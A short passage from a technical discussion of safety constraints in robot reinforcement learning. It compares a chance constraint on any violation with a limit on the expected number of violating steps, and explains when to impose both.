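The choice between the two requirements therefore depends on what happens after the first visit. If later steps add no harm, the joint chance constraint is the right measure. If the robot can recover and damage builds up with time, E[N] is the better measure, with a limit derived from the damage that the operator can tolerate. When both the number of bad runs and their length matter, a designer can impose both limits. With ten steps and δ = 5%, imposing both is useful only if the limit on E[N] is between 0.05 and 0.5, because outside that range one limit implies the other. With the violation flag in the state, the learner then applies one penalty to the first visit and another to every visit, including the first, and the exact optimum may require a mixture of up to three policies.
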